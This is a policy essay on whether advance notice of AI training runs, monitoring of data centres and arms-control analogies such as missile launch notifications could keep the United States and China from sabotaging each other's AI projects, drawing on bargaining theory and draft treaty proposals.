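Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, addresses the fear of a rival's success more directly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he rejects the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose under the name MAIM, and recommends restraint and resilience instead. He argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He thinks each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misunderstanding could then start a war.

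The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against open bombardment and weaker against covert sabotage of a single training run, which supporters of MAIM expect to be enough. The objection about intelligence applies to every method, since a saboteur also has to know which run to disrupt.

The two camps also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, Mazarr among them, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. This argument holds only if the target is making such a bid. A state that sabotaged a harmless cloud service would have attacked someone who was not threatening it, even if it believed otherwise.

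Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would support this promise by being open about its own policy and visibly restrained in using new AI abilities. It would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its data centres and the rest of society harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience first. They also want the United States to be able to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces, so that it could survive the transition to AGI whoever was ahead.

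Warning changes the government's estimate of the chance that a project is a real bid, whereas reassurance and resilience raise the chance needed to justify a strike. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, this threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8 if stronger data centres cut the chance of a successful strike from one half to one quarter. It also rises to 0.8 if restraint convinces the government that a rival's success would harm it by 50 instead of 100. In either case, the ambiguous sign, which implies a 0.5 chance of a real bid, no longer justifies an attack.

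Mueller's essay in Kreps and colleagues adds threatening retaliation as a third way to raise the threshold for a strike. He doubts that this would deter a saboteur who expected to stay hidden. Protection has problems too, because a state pays for it in advance and an attacker can look for whatever has been left exposed.

Some forms of protection would also work against shared warning. Mazarr lists hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure as ways to make it resilient. A hidden data centre is harder to attack, but a rival that discovers it will wonder why its owner hid it. Spare capacity and better physical defences would give some of the same protection without making the site's purpose harder to prove.

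Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the United States and China trust each other too little. His case also depends on superintelligence arriving, as he expects, in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance gives one state control over the others. He thinks leaders will see this and be less tempted to attack, but he concedes that they could change their minds if a single threshold appeared that left one side facing strategic defeat. An accurate warning that a project was approaching such a threshold would strengthen the case for striking it.

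## The view that warning leaves the motive for a strike in place

Sceptics start with a case in which the warning is accurate and the worried government believes it. Suppose a notice, an inspection and a hotline call all confirm that a rival's training run will end in 21 days and leave the rival far stronger than anyone else. Nobody has misread anything, so the two sides have no mistake to clear up in talks. The worried government will be unable to resist the rival once the run ends, so it may prefer to attack while it still can. The rival could promise restraint, but it faces a commitment problem, meaning that it cannot credibly promise not to use the power it is about to gain.

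### Why a fully informed government might attack

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why rational governments ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want and some peaceful division of the same benefits should always leave both better off. He argues that governments miss such bargains because they conceal or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Better information can help with concealment and bluffing, but not when one side will later have good reason to break the deal, which is how Fearon explains preventive war.

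In an example with invented numbers, a worried state and its rival share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. Each now has a 0.5 chance of winning a war. The winner would take all the benefits for the rest of the period, but the war would destroy a fifth of their value. After one year, a training run will raise the rival's chance of winning to 0.9. From then on, the rival could expect 72 a year from a war, so it will accept no less in peace, and the worried state can get at most 28.

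| The worried state's position | First year | Each later year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks now | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| It waits, and the rival's chance rises to 0.9 | at most 100 | at most 28 | at most 352 |
| It waits, and the rival's chance rises only to 0.7 | at most 100 | at most 44 | at most 496 |
| The rival keeps to an even split | 50 | 50 | 500 |

The worried state attacks even if the rival offers it everything in the first year. Both would do better with an even split than with war, which gives each an expected 400, and the rival would gladly promise an even split today. From the second year, though, the rival could get 72 a year by threatening war, and no court could make it settle for 50. Both governments already know all these numbers, so a hotline would add no information. The worried state does not expect an attack. Like any declining state in Fearon's account,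 it fights because it fears the terms of the later peace.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that several kinds of war share this cause, a large shift in power that happens too fast for the rising state to prevent an attack by making concessions. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If the run raised the rival's chance only to 0.7, the left side would be 0.16 and the declining state would do better to wait. It would also do better to wait if the chance rose to 0.9 in four yearly steps, because the rival could then make concessions along the way. An AI system that automated AI research is worrying on this account because the shift might be both large and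 fast.

Powell adds that a state may fight if the cost of deterring its rival indefinitely is higher than the expected cost of trying to remove the threat. A standoff that required decades of spying, inspections and hardened data centres could become that expensive.

Two historical cases give the theory some support. Powell points out that as Britain learned more about Hitler during the 1930s, it became more certain that it could not satisfy him, which made war more likely. Fearon describes how German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

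In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the problem to AI. He finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States after it had gained a decisive lead, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI itself, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. He expects that the United States might be unwilling to accept so strict a constraint.

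*Hedging for Better Bets* offers a less pessimistic model of rising powers. In it, the declining state does not know whether its interests conflict with the rising state's, and it responds with limited containment short of war. Containment leaves a hostile rising state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so cooperative gestures become believable enough to avert a preventive war, even when power shifts a great deal. This result depends on the possibility that the two states have compatible goals. If each already knows that the other wants dominance, the motive to strike remains.

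### When better information does prevent a strike

The bargaining example takes the training run as given, but a real government could forbid it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. In their model, peace prevails if rivals can see that choice perfectly, because the state does not make an investment that it knows would bring a preventive war. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its new power as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it has invested.

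With the same numbers, the rival gets 500 from an even split. It does not start an open run, because that would provoke a war and leave it with an expected 400. A hidden run would give it 50 in the first year and at least 72 in each of the next nine, for a total of at least 698. The worried state can get 400 by attacking. If it waits, it gets 500 if there is no hidden run and at most 302 if there is one. It therefore attacks once it thinks a hidden run is slightly more likely than not.

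This result supports advance notice and inspection, because a rival that can show it has not started a run removes the reason to attack it. But in the model, peace depends on the threat of preventive war. If a government promised never to strike, whatever it learned, its rival could start the run openly. Debs and Monteiro's result therefore supports Hendrycks and colleagues, who want openness to back up a threat of sabotage, more than it supports people who want openness to replace the threat.

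The information must also arrive while a strike could still work, and it must concern a choice the rival could have made differently. AI companies train larger models every year to win customers. A government cannot threaten war over each new model, and steady progress across an industry resembles economic growth more than a decision to build a weapon. If power shifted that way, the commitment problem would remain even if everyone could see the shift happening.

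### Whether anyone would have attacked

Other sceptics doubt that the motive would ever lead to a strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney examine MAIM as a prediction about how states will behave. They point out that governments now treat AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unthinkable, and that both attitudes would have to change before a state would strike. Leaders would also need to be very confident that a rival's AI would let it dominate them, and the rival could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

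An attacker would also risk retaliation, including the nuclear response that American generals have suggested for the worst cyberattacks. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The attack might also achieve little, since the developer could rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere.

If nobody was going to order a strike, a warning arrangement could still get the credit for preventing one. Ten years without a strike would not show that a hotline had worked. The hotline might still be useful for accidents, but it would be hard to justify giving foreign inspectors access to sensitive sites to prevent an attack.

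Delaney's own estimates make a strike look less remote. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying all three gives the 25 percent or so that he assigns to MAIM working as predicted. The first two alone imply a 42 percent chance of such attacks, which could be cyberattacks or covert sabotage as well as missile strikes. The figures are personal judgements, but if they are right, the danger is large enough to be worth reducing. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

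### What a rival could gain from talking

Opponents of dialogue expect a rival to exploit it. When the US government planned AI talks with China in May 2026, Semafor reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Another Democrat, Andy Kim, was open to the idea, and the Republican James Lankford supported it. The planned talks were about keeping advanced models away from non-state groups. Notices of training runs would have to disclose much more, so Blumenthal's objection would apply more strongly to them.

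Governments can also use diplomacy to deceive. Fearon recounts that in July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down. A government could use talks about a training run in the same way unless it had to stop the run during the talks.

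China also has some reason to be suspicious. Delaney lists confidence-building measures among the policies that would suit someone who wants the United States to race ahead, because they could persuade China that America did not plan to crush it. He hopes that would be true, but a Chinese official could not be sure. Wildeford and Delaney also describe an openly secretive strategy, in which the United States would protect its data centres, threaten massive retaliation and make its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff with poorly coordinated red lines.

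Theft could weaken China's motive to attack, which complicates the use of theft fears as an argument against warning as a way to prevent strikes. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state will gain a decisive lead, partly because China could keep up by stealing model weights. A leak that hurt American companies could therefore reduce the shift in power that China fears. The objection is weakest against a simple channel for reporting incidents, since officials can report an escaped model without revealing how its developer trained it.

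### A halt in place of a warning

Researchers at MIRI think warning would not reduce the main danger, because they expect superintelligence to threaten everyone whichever state builds it. In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that sabotage would only delay such a project. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI work, yet both kept advancing. He also finds the MAIM argument for inspections circular, because states would need the inspections to know whether a project had crossed the red line that triggers the threat. He would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

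*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that turns this into detailed rules. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission, and smaller ones would not.

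Before a run in the middle range began, the government would report the run's code, data and expected size to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Governments would also have to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, at a declared site. They would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would also run their own checks.

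If one member suspected another of breaking the rules, the dispute would go through these steps:

1. The worried government states its concern to the other government and to the coalition's executive council.
2. The accused government acknowledges the message within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the explanation fails to settle the matter, the council can order an inspection of the suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours.
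4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attack.

Scher and colleagues set short deadlines because they want governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but the deadlines may still be too long in some cases. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site of that size, it could perform more than forty times that many operations while its rival waited five days for an explanation. A run over the limit would not necessarily produce superintelligence, but the rival would not know how close it was.

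### Whether the draft would end unilateral strikes

The draft would still allow unilateral strikes. Any member could take Protective Actions if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. It should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it could skip them in an emergency, and the draft does not require it to wait for others to agree that there is one. The attacker would publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council would review the attack for compliance.

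The council's consensus rule makes collective action especially difficult in the most dangerous case, a dispute between the United States and China, which would be its first two members. Either could block a special inspection of its own territory, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the agreement. The council could act against a smaller state that both powers opposed. In a dispute between the two, the worried government would have only its own intelligence and the routine monitoring to rely on, and would decide for itself whether to strike.

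In the draft, mainly the rules for strikes and the judgement afterwards are collective. That could still limit escalation, as MAIM's known ladder of responses is meant to do. But the promise not to retaliate has its own commitment problem, because a nuclear-armed state that had just lost its data centres might decide that the attack was not measured.

The limits on training would do more to prevent strikes than the procedure would. Fearon's analysis suggests why, since a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength if that saves it from attack. If neither the United States nor China can finish a run that would let it dominate the other, neither has to rely on the other's promise of restraint. But the draft leaves existing chips in use, so a state could still break out of the limits quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they expect that strong monitoring and a readiness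 to enforce the rules will be enough. They also say governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Warning as a first step

Supporters of warning can reply that governments rarely begin with limits, and that officials who have exchanged notices for years will find it easier to negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues describe a similar path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other the location and capacity of their data centres every year, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips were being used only after taking these steps.

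The sceptics' theory implies that the limits introduced in the later steps would have to keep any one state's gain small enough for its rival to accept, as in the version of the example where the rival's chance of winning stops at 0.7. The two governments would also need to test the checks before relying on them. A leading state could compensate the other for what it was losing. Fearon notes that European powers which gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, to reduce the incentive for a preventive war. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest pooling resources so that countries could benefit without running entirely independent programmes.

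Until such limits existed, each government would learn from the notices how quickly the other was advancing, but the advance would be just as threatening. The limits would also get harder to check over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, three years from now, work that currently takes 100,000 chips would take fewer than 4,000. They think intelligence services can probably find only sites with about 10,000 chips or more.

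## Can a training run be announced in a way a rival can rely on?

Advance notification is less demanding for governments than inspections or limits on training. Nuclear rivals have announced missile tests since 1971 so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Washington and Moscow have kept giving notice through some very bad periods in their relations, which is an encouraging precedent for announcing training runs. But the notices work because of particular features of a missile launch, and a training run shares few of them.

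### From the accidents agreement to the 24-hour rule

The United States and the Soviet Union made the first such promise in September 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each had to announce any planned launch of a missile that would leave its own territory in the direction of the other. The agreement set no minimum notice period, and it required no notice for a missile fired from one end of the Soviet Union to the other. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of launch notices by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), adds that the two governments had to report unexplained nuclear incidents and interference with their missile warning systems.

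The two governments then agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle the messages, signing the agreement on 15 September 1987 (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 8 March 1988*, 1988). The centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, have translators and experts who exchange the notices that arms agreements require.

The launch agreement of May 1988 uses these centres and covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* requires a government to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. A notice is valid for four days, so a launch announced for 1 June may take place on any day up to 4 June. A government that cancels the launch doesn't have to say so.

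Each side can still keep much secret. For a launch from a submarine, it only has to name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, and it decides how large an impact area to declare. It does not have to give the type of missile or the reason for the test. START I, a 1991 arms-reduction treaty, also required each side to disclose the missile type and give access to the data the missile broadcast in flight, but those requirements lapsed in 2009.

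### The rocket that Norway had announced

In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier through diplomatic channels, but the message did not reach the crews watching Russia's early-warning radar. Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. The alarm ended minutes later, when the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

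Norway's notice was accurate and early, but it failed because nobody passed it to the people who needed it. The 1988 agreement did not help because it covers only the strategic missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union, now Russia. A lost notice of a training run would probably do less harm, because a government that spotted the site would have days to ask about it. Even so, the analysts who study satellite images may work in a different agency from the diplomats who receive foreign messages, so governments would have to decide in advance who passes a notice to whom.

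The 1995 alarm added to American and Russian interest in a more ambitious system. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. The centre never opened. Alberque and colleagues describe years of disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax, and the governments gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Meanwhile, the two governments kept sending each other the simple notices agreed in 1988.

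### Which arrangements still operate

Other governments have adopted versions of the same idea. The table covers the main ones.

| Arrangement | Minimum notice | Launches covered | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | 24 hours | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Still operating between the United States and Russia |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | None in the text | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | 145 countries take part, but China does not |
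| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | 72 hours | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, with exceptions | In force, with complaints about missing notices |
| Russia-China agreement, 2009 | 24 hours | Space rockets, and missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in specified directions | Extended to December 2030 |
| United States and China | None | Whatever each chooses to announce | No agreement |

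The Hague Code is a political commitment, and its history shows that notices depend heavily on reciprocity. Russia began sending notices under the Code in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending its own in 2010, partly to bring Russia back.

Russia wanted the 2009 launch-notification agreement with China because China fires most of its intercontinental test missiles north or north-east, towards Russian territory. Each government must announce its launches and confirm them within 48 hours afterwards. After the first five years, though, either may leave up to two launches a year unannounced. An agreement on AI training runs could include a similar allowance to make governments that value secrecy more willing to sign, but even one unannounced run might be the one a rival most needed to know about.

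New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The 1988 agreement has no end date and does not depend on New START. Russia kept sending notices after it stopped carrying out New START in 2023, and it told the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. In August 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said the two countries were still exchanging launch notices, according to *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT. The notices are largely confidential, so outsiders have to rely on such statements and on the absence of complaints from either side.

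### China's notices to the United States

China has avoided negotiating a launch agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest it may fear that giving notice would help American intelligence prepare to observe its tests. It has still given notice of two recent launches into the Pacific. In September 2024 it told the United States and four other countries less than a day before testing an intercontinental missile. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile about 7,000 km into the South Pacific. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, report that China gave the United States and Japan only hours of notice and Australia about 23 hours.

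American and Chinese officials disagreed about the value of China's 2026 notice of a missile test. An American official complained that it was late and lacked detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). In Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026), a Chinese defence spokesperson presented it as evidence of openness.

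Some of China's neighbours objected to the test itself. *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (Liang, 2026) reports that Japan urged China not to go ahead and that Australia called the test destabilising. Both had received notice and knew what the launch was. A government told about a rival's training run could likewise understand the announcement and still want the run stopped.

On 11 August 2026 the United States and 40 other governments issued the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026), which calls for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. It asks that each notice give the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the direction. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound, RT reports. In November the leaders of China, Russia and the United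 States met and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention launch notices.

If a government sends notices only when it chooses, its rivals can learn little from its silence. If Russia launched a strategic missile without notice, the United States would have reason for alarm, because Russia has promised to announce every such launch. An unannounced Chinese launch means much less, since China often tests missiles over its own territory without telling anyone. Silence about training runs would be just as hard to interpret unless governments had promised to announce every run above a certain size.

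### How a training run differs from a launch

A missile launch happens at one moment, and the missile comes down within the hour, so both governments can agree on whether it went as announced. The start and end of a training run are harder to identify. Developers try out smaller versions first, restart after failures, and often train a model further after the main computation ends. They may also split one run between several sites or train several models at the same site. A notice would therefore need an agreed definition of a run. For instance, a run might begin when a single job has used more than half of a site's chips for 48 hours.

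A rival can also check within minutes whether a missile's launch area and direction match the notice, because satellites detect the heat of its engines and radar tracks its flight. At a data centre, outsiders can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but not what the chips are calculating. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that size is a clue, because a cluster drawing one gigawatt makes economic sense only for training a leading model. Size becomes a less reliable clue if companies have enough customers, or enough AI systems doing research, to keep such a large site busy.

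Launch notices do the sender little harm because they reveal little that the rival would not soon see for itself. The rival gains at most a day or so to get its sensors ready, though China may consider even that too much. A rival that received the dates and location of a training run would have weeks to plan sabotage or theft. Belfield wants developers to share such details partly so that their own government's cyber agencies can protect the run from spies and saboteurs. Notifying a rival would give the same details to one of the governments those agencies are guarding against.

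A launch notice also addresses what the recipient fears. A government that picks up a missile on radar wants to know whether it is under attack, and it can use the declared impact area to see where the missile should land. The start and end dates of a training run don't show how the rival will use the finished model.

### A sample notice

The confidence-building measures that Shoker and colleagues collected at the 2023 workshop did not include notice of training runs. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as their home governments. Belfield's list of what they could share before a run is a better starting point, but he was not writing about notices to a rival state. The table therefore adapts his list to the hypothetical remote site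 with about 100,000 chips. All the table's entries are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Could a rival check it from outside? | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Coordinates, owner, 200 megawatts of power | Largely, by satellite | Little, if the rival has already found the site |
| Start and end | 1 March to 29 May | Partly, from signs of heavy power use | Release plans, and the best time for sabotage |
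| Expected compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Only an upper limit | Costs, and roughly how able the model will be |
| Purpose | General commercial model | No | Little if vague, a great deal if exact |
| Training data | Text, images and computer code, no biological sequences | No | Trade secrets and possible copyright claims |
| Expected capability | Below an agreed level for automating AI research | No, though tests of the finished model could help | How far ahead the developer is |
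| Tests during training | Every two weeks, with an outside evaluator | Partly, if the evaluator can speak freely | Weaknesses, if the entry is detailed |

The site is the easiest entry in an announcement to check. Belfield points out that satellites can often identify a data centre's power supply too, such as on-site gas turbines or a link to a nearby power station. Naming the site need not make an attack more likely. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged the facilities' coordinates every year since 1992, even during conflict.

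The rival could check the compute entry with arithmetic. A run performs n × r × u × t operations, where n is the number of chips, r is each chip's maximum operations per second, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40 percent of that, 100,000 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, which fits the sample entry. Even at full speed they could perform only about 7.8 × 10²⁶, so the rival would know that any higher figure was false.

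An understated figure would be harder to expose. If the notice declared 10²⁶ operations, the chips could finish the work in about 29 days. The rival could ask what the chips would be doing for the other 61 days. The developer might reply that they would be serving customers, and nobody outside the building could tell whether that was true.

Belfield suggests checking the announced dates, compute, amount of data and expected capability against one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between these quantities, known as scaling laws, so entries that don't fit together should prompt questions. This would catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies, but a government planning to deceive its rival could use the same laws to invent entries that fit perfectly. The rival therefore also needs evidence from another source, such as the site's power use.

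A worried government would care most about the entry for expected capability, which may be wrong even when the developer is honest. Shoker and colleagues note that a model's abilities are often unclear even after training, and that testers keep discovering new ones. If a model turned out much stronger than announced, the rival could not easily tell a bad forecast from a lie. Belfield accepts that training can bring surprises and wants developers to explain how they will watch for them. Similarly, a notice to a rival would need to include a promise to send a correction as soon as the forecast changed.

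A notice that gave only the site, dates and maximum compute would be closest to the 1988 agreement. Companies could probably accept it, and a rival could check part of it. It would give a worried government an end date to compare with its own estimates, which in the hypothetical case range from 21 days to more than 180. But it would leave out the purpose and expected capability, which largely determine whether the government has anything to fear.

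### What developers tell their own governments

A government can announce only the training runs it knows about. Governments know about their missile launches because their own armed forces carry them out, but companies carry out many of the largest training runs. A government that relied on voluntary reports from companies could send its rival an honest but incomplete notice.

European Union law requires developers to report large training runs. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The duty also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU, so some developers must already report to a foreign authority. It does not apply to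 models made only for military or national security purposes, though a rival would probably fear those most.

The United States introduced a similar requirement and then dropped it. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports. Belfield, writing at the start of 2025, lists both the order and the proposed rule as sources of existing duties. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the rule.

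The department had wanted to know how companies protected their models, since hostile actors might disable or manipulate them. A rival could use the same information to find weak points, so a government would have to remove details from even a full domestic report before sending it abroad, and the rival would know that details were missing.

### What a compute threshold misses

Lawmakers use compute thresholds because developers can estimate compute before a run starts and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A threshold would also keep the number of notices manageable. However, some of the work most likely to alarm a rival could stay below it.

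One gap is training that comes after the main run. Suppose the developer at the sample site finishes its model and then uses another 5 percent of the original compute to teach it to do AI research. At the same speed, this would take four or five days and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. An agreement that required notice of each new run above 10²⁶ operations would miss it. Counting a model's total training would not help much, because the model would have passed the threshold months earlier and the extra training would not trigger a new notice.

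Using a model does not count as training. Once the weights are finished, the same 100,000 chips could run a very large number of copies of an automated researcher. A government that fears an intelligence recursion fears this moment most, and it could not learn from a training notice when the copies started running.

Automated research could also consist of thousands of small experiments, each far below the threshold. Some might yield better algorithms, which would reduce the compute needed for the next model. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more ordinary commercial work each time.

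Missile agreements have similar gaps. The India-Pakistan agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. Alberque and colleagues call the incident one of the most serious recent crises between the two countries. An agreement to announce tests in advance could not have warned Pakistan of an accident, but the incident shows that a dangerous weapon can fall outside the agreed category. The Russia-China agreement covers only missiles fired in certain directions, and direction is becoming less important as missile ranges increase.

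A broader trigger could cover all heavy use of a large site. A government might have to report when a single developer used more than 20,000 chips for AI research, whether to train a new model, improve an old one or run automated researchers. This would be closer to what a rival fears, but harder to see from outside, since chips draw power whatever they are working on. Companies would also have to disclose much more of their everyday research.

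### Testing notices before relying on them

A government could test on its own how well outsiders can check a notice. Officials with full access to the country's data centres could prepare ten pairs of notices, each with one true and one false. Analysts would then try to pick out the true ones, using only the kinds of evidence a foreign intelligence service could collect. Analysts who guessed would get five right on average, and nine or more only about once in a hundred attempts. If the analysts did well when the false notices changed the site or the dates, but no better than chance when they changed the purpose or the expected capability, negotiators would know that a rival could rely only on the site and the dates.

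Two governments could follow this with a trial exchange about runs that had ended a year earlier, since companies would lose less by revealing old plans. Each side could compare the notices with satellite images from that time, records of chip purchases, and the abilities of the models later released. If the results were good, the governments could start announcing a few runs in advance and record how often dates slipped and capability forecasts turned out wrong. That record would show how much error to expect from an honest notice, so that a one-week delay would not look like deception.

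Governments would learn less from such a trial about the case they fear most, in which a rival sends accurate notices about fifty commercial models and a false one about the fifty-first. Missile notices carry a similar risk. The India-Pakistan agreement allows several launches in one announced period, and Alberque and colleagues point out that this could deepen fears of a surprise attack under cover of a test. But radar would reveal such an attack within minutes, whereas a false notice about a training run might go undetected until the model was finished, unless someone could check what was happening inside the data centre.

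## Does monitoring declared sites reassure a rival or show it where to strike?

A government that doubts a rival's notice about a training run needs to know what the chips at the site are doing. The rival may refuse monitoring, because anyone who learns enough to confirm the notice may also learn how to disrupt the run. Some monitoring methods expose much more than others, and an attacker may already know some of what monitoring would reveal.

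### What outsiders can learn about a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options for verifying work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Monitors need more than one method, because no single method can confirm both that the declared work is what its owner says it is and that no other large-scale work is going on, at known data centres or hidden ones.

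| Method | What it shows | What it cannot show | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | What the chips are calculating | In use already |
| Power measurements | How hard the site is working | Which computation used the power | Meters exist, but the analysis needs research |
| Chip records | How many chips an owner should have | What the chips are doing | Records exist, but rivals would have to share them |
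| Inspectors and cameras | Whether anyone has added, removed or altered chips | What the chips are calculating | Partly ready |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possibly the purpose of the work, and hidden sites | Anything that loyal staff conceal | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| Devices attached to the chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Work done elsewhere | Still in research |
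| Functions built into the chips | The most detailed record of their use | Work on chips without them | Some in use, but not secure enough against a determined state |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence. Power measurements can set a limit on how much computing took place. Suppose meters at the hypothetical 200-megawatt site record 432 gigawatt-hours over 90 days, the most it could use at full power. If the declared run accounts for only 320 gigawatt-hours, the owner has to explain the other 112. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that estimating computing from power use is difficult at a site that mixes old chips with newer, more efficient ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

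Chip records are useful because few companies make the most advanced chips, but small errors in them matter. If a country's records should cover 500,000 chips but are only 95 percent complete, 25,000 chips could be missing from them. At the speed assumed for the sample notice, those chips could do a quarter of the declared run's computation in the same 90 days.

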